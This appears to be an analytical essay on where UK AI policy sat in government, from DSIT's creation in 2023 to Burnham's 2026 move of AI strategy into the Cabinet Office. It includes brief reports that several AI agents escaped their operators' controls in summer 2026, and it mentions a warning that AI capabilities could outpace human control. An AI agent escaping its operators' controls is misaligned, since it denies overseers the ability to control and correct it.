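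AI teams also grew in parts of government that the reorganisation had not moved into DSIT. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for public services, started outside DSIT in November 2023 with 30 staff. It later moved to DSIT, and by September 2024 it had 43 staff and permission for 70 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). Bhatti told MPs that at least 15 other departments had teams working on the risks of AI in their own fields. This spread across departments suggests that the merger was not the main cause of the growth.

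The best argument that the move helped is speed. The taskforce needed expertise in digital regulation, which had been in DCMS, and a say in government spending on computing, which had been part of the science brief in BEIS. In 2022 two secretaries of state would have had to agree on who ran the taskforce, while in 2023 Donelan was responsible for both subjects. This may well have saved some weeks. But Sunak backed the taskforce personally, and a prime minister can usually settle a dispute between two departments. The Vaccine Taskforce, on which it was modelled, had also worked quickly inside BEIS under the old structure.

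The move probably affected where the new teams went more than how many there were. DSIT was the obvious home for the taskforce, and then for the institute, because it combined science and digital policy. That put the Office next to two organisations with more money and more direct access to ministers.

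## Was a science and technology department the right place for AI policy?

DSIT lasted less than three and a half years, and people who worked in or studied it still disagree about whether AI policy belonged there. Its defenders wanted one minister to handle AI together with the research, data and regulation connected to it. The main alternative was to run AI policy from the centre of government, close to the prime minister, on the grounds that AI affects every department. Andy Burnham chose this alternative when he became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT.

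### One department for technology

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, published a cautious assessment of Sunak's reorganisation in February 2023. *Rishi Sunak's new departments must work together to succeed*, by Giles Wilkes, described a trade-off between breadth and focus. A large department can cover related subjects with one strategy, as BEIS had tried to do with business and energy, while a small one lets its secretary of state concentrate on fewer subjects. Sunak had mostly chosen focus, but DSIT also combined subjects that had belonged to separate departments.

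Wilkes saw some sense in keeping digital policy next to culture, because most news and entertainment now reaches people electronically. But he thought a culture ministry was an odd home for a subject so important to the economy. He put the output of British film and music at perhaps £8–10 billion, less than the five biggest technology firms receive in sales in a week. The comparison overstates the gap because it sets a contribution to British GDP against worldwide sales, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

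This is a good reason to take AI out of DCMS but a weaker one to take it out of BEIS, which was an economic ministry and already held the research budget. Wilkes did not discuss AI, but another of his points fits the Office well, because two departments and two Cabinet ministers had shared responsibility for it. He argued that technology companies would have one place to go in government, and the prime minister would have one Cabinet minister to hold responsible when something went wrong.

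He had doubts too. Any division between departments separates some related subjects, and competition and consumer policy, which matter a great deal to technology firms, had gone to the Department for Business and Trade. He also wondered whether small departments could stand up to the Treasury, which usually gives next year's budget priority over ten-year plans.

By 2026 the think tank was defending DSIT more warmly. Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called DSIT's creation a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic. She described AI as "expansive and ill-defined" and thought the department's great advantage was being able to consider it alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital strategy.

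Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to influence the rest of government, which is close to what Wilkes had feared. She also conceded that reorganisations are expensive. New IT, aligning civil servants' pay and lost productivity can together cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

Sunak's creation of DSIT had similar costs, so the cost argument shows only that his successors needed a strong reason to undo it, not that he was right to do it. On influence, Dunlop's answer was that Burnham should have given DSIT the backing it needed. That may be true, but if a department's influence depends on the prime minister's backing, that is also an argument for putting the work in the prime minister's own office.

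Ben Johnson, a former special adviser at DSIT, made a more practical case in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). He argued that DSIT had kept the people working on supply chains, scientific research and regulation in one department, with a team of ministers paying attention to them. He did not think a single AI minister could bring them together from several departments.

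Others quoted in the article were glad to see DSIT go, but they were mostly thinking about science. Greg Clark, who had signed the AI Sector Deal as business secretary, wanted science back with business because "government has too many silos". George Freeman, the minister who in 2022 had explained the Office's two reporting lines, complained that DSIT had become an "AI deep-tech department focused on Google". That may be a fair criticism of its science policy, but it is almost a point in DSIT's favour on AI policy, since it implies that AI got more of the department's attention than anything else did.

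### The Blair–Hague proposals

Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, made the best-known early case for moving AI closer to the prime minister. They put their names to Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues' *A New National Purpose* (2023), which the Tony Blair Institute published that June, four months after Sunak created DSIT.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues mainly blamed the advice government was getting. They argued that its existing channels had "failed to anticipate the trajectory of progress". Its advisers had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT was headline news. The government's own AI strategy made little or no mention of them. Macon-Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council and listen more to the leading companies.

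They were milder about the Office for AI. They described the government's foresight about AI as mostly ad hoc and thought its effect on policy often depended on the outlook of whoever was in charge. They wrote that the Office "should be well placed" to do better, but that it would need dedicated foresight units because officials would otherwise keep putting long-term work aside. They proposed a team with specialists in fields including computer science, economics, law and crisis response to work through possible futures with every department. The Office would also run a panel of outside experts and warn departments where fast progress in AI made long, inflexible commitments risky.

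They did not claim here that the Office was in the wrong department. Their plan relied on DSIT, since it called for a joint team of DSIT and Number 10 staff that would work first on AI. The plan would have given the Office a harder job and better connections, but kept it in DSIT, where Sunak had put it.

They went further with the Foundation Model Taskforce. They wrote that its lead "must report directly to the prime minister", and that the taskforce should have legal freedoms like those of the Vaccine Taskforce and the authority to recruit its own team. In April the government had already promised that the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the practical difference was apparently that its lead would not also report to the technology secretary.

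Macon-Cooney and colleagues noticed that the vaccine comparison was imperfect, because buying vaccines had required little from the rest of Whitehall, whereas the AI taskforce would have to work with many departments. That favours placing the taskforce at the centre of government, where a team can more easily get other departments to cooperate. But they also wanted to shield it from normal Whitehall processes, and it is hard to see how a team could work closely with other departments while being protected from their procedures.

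The government closed the AI Council that month, but the Office does not seem to have got its foresight units before DSIT absorbed it. The central AI risk function was probably the nearest equivalent.

### DSIT at its largest

Labour expanded DSIT after winning the July 2024 general election. According to Say's *Government digital functions move to DSIT*, three Cabinet Office teams were moving there: the Central Digital and Data Office, the Incubator for AI, and the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website. Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state, told MPs that his was the only department allowed to make significant changes of this kind. DSIT also took on responsibility for cyber security in June 2025, according to an accountability statement it published about a week before its abolition (DSIT, 2026).

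This was the fullest test of the one-department idea. DSIT now had the officials who wrote AI policy, the institute that tested AI models and the teams that built digital tools for the rest of government. For a time one junior minister, Feryal Clark, was responsible for all of them. The UK government's description of her post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, lists AI regulation, the AI Security Institute and digital public services.

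The results were mixed at best. Trendall (2026) reports in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that a Commons committee found that shifting priorities and delays caused by the digital centre's 2024 move from the Cabinet Office had "hamstrung" the government's plan for digital services. The MPs thought the centre should have stayed in the Cabinet Office because every department now depends on digital services, but they did not recommend moving it back, since another reorganisation partway through the parliament would have been unrealistic.

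Their finding is about digital services rather than AI policy, and it doesn't separate the problems caused by moving from the merits of the new department. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that putting related teams in one department is enough to make them work well together. Dunlop acknowledged some of the same problems, including difficulty in filling senior posts, but believed that the worst was over for DSIT by 2026.

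### The move to the centre in July 2026

Burnham split DSIT three ways. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). GDS, telecoms and online safety went to DCMS, which regained the word "Digital" in its name. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, according to the government's factsheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce would drive the strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham had created to house Number 10 and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him and his Cabinet.

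The government's general reason for closing DSIT was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the basis of all industry, culture and public services, so they belonged in the departments where they could have the most direct effect. For AI, ministers did nearly the opposite and concentrated the strategy in one place, citing the urgency of changing how the civil service works. Both decisions may be right, but the factsheet does not explain why AI should be the exception.

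Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser and until then the science minister, as the taskforce's chair. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as the model of an empowered unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". But that taskforce had worked inside BEIS, so its success is evidence for giving a team access to the prime minister, which a departmental team can also have. The claim that AI was at the centre of government "for the first time" was also questionable, since Sunak's taskforce had reported to him and the Incubator for AI had come from the Cabinet Office.

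The new reporting lines are complicated. Vallance reports to Burnham. The taskforce reports to both Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan has posts in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Ollie Ilott, previously DSIT's director general for AI, leads the taskforce's officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

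So AI policy now spans two departments, as it did before 2023, but the people involved are much more senior. The old Office answered to a director in each department, while Narayan attends Cabinet and the taskforce's chair can take a dispute straight to the prime minister.

Dunlop's main objection was that the change separated AI from GDS. Narayan works for two departments, and neither includes GDS or the Incubator for AI, which had by then become part of GDS. Dunlop also pointed out that GDS had struggled to change the rest of government when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre does not guarantee success.

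DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, supports her factual claims. The Government Chief AI Officer is in GDS at DCMS, although the Cabinet Office leads on AI adoption across the civil service. DCMS also has teams for the data economy and for cyber security. Its list of public bodies includes the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office. Burnham's changes therefore also undid Sunak's decision to put data protection and AI policy under one secretary of state.

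The teams may still cooperate, since officials routinely work across departments. But when they disagree, two or three secretaries of state may have to settle matters that one could have settled in 2025.

### Where AI regulation went, and how the taskforce has worked

The transfer was slow, and for several weeks ministers did not confirm who was going where. In August, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, wrote to three secretaries of state to ask whether a list in the press of where teams would go was accurate. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reports that she accepted that spreading science and technology policy across government "has merit", but feared that important subjects would become a lower priority.

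She had asked for an answer by 21 August. The Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) dates the ministers' reply to 8 September, eighteen days late. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), a summary of the reply, reports that it was still not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go, and that ministers hoped to finish by the end of the month. It also shows that AI policy was divided further, with overall strategy in the Cabinet Office and growth, innovation and infrastructure in BIST.

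The July factsheet does not mention AI regulation. The best guide to which department is responsible for it is which minister speaks about it, and that has usually been Narayan. After several AI agents escaped their operators' controls over the summer, he set out the government's response in a statement from the Cabinet Office. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) promised to work with the security minister to consider stronger protections through existing cyber security rules and guidance.

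In his October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) went a little further: "We will legislate wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office and BIST published the speech jointly. In it, he described working closely with Lisa Nandy, the secretary of state at DCMS, on harms to the public. Narayan seems to lead on regulation but need all three departments for much of it.

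Campaigners complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, that the government had not answered a parliamentary report on AI and human rights, although its reply was due on 14 November. One late reply is weak evidence against the new structure, especially as the AI white paper was also late under the old one.

The move has produced more results in access to the prime minister. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day, according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself. The Lords had asked for such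 a committee years earlier.

That was fast, and would probably have been harder through a separate department. But Burnham also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which had developed its expertise inside DSIT. The episode suggests that a department can build a specialist body well and the prime minister can then make good use of it when it sits nearby.

Much less is public about the taskforce's main job, which is to improve public services and economic growth. Jade Leung, the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up that full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became the taskforce's security adviser. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course".

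Parliament's scrutiny has become less direct. While DSIT existed, MPs had one committee whose main business included AI policy. With no department left to oversee, Onwurah's committee would cover only the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026).

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

The cost of reorganising is the easiest to measure. The departments could publish what they spent on IT, pay and temporary staff, and how long senior posts stayed vacant. Nobody seems to have done this properly after 2023, so Dunlop had to rely on general estimates.

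Her claim that separating AI from GDS will slow the spread of AI in public services is also testable. The technology is improving so quickly that use would probably rise under any structure, so a rise would be weak evidence against her. A better test would compare projects that need both the Cabinet Office and DCMS with similar ones that a single department can run, and see which meet their deadlines. The Commons committee's work on the 2024 move shows that MPs can investigate this sort of delay.

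The Blair–Hague argument about foresight can also be tested. Ministers could publish the scenarios that officials prepared, and outsiders could check whether they covered events such as the escapes of AI agents in 2026. Speed is harder to judge. The institute's letter reached the public within a day, but there is no comparable warning from the DSIT years.

Some of the dispute is about priorities. Freeman thought AI had crowded out other technologies, and counts of staff or projects cannot show how much attention each technology deserves. Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) says that ministers' clout and ability matter more than departmental structure. That may well be right, but the July 2026 changes are a poor test of it, because Burnham replaced the department and raised the AI minister's rank at the same time.
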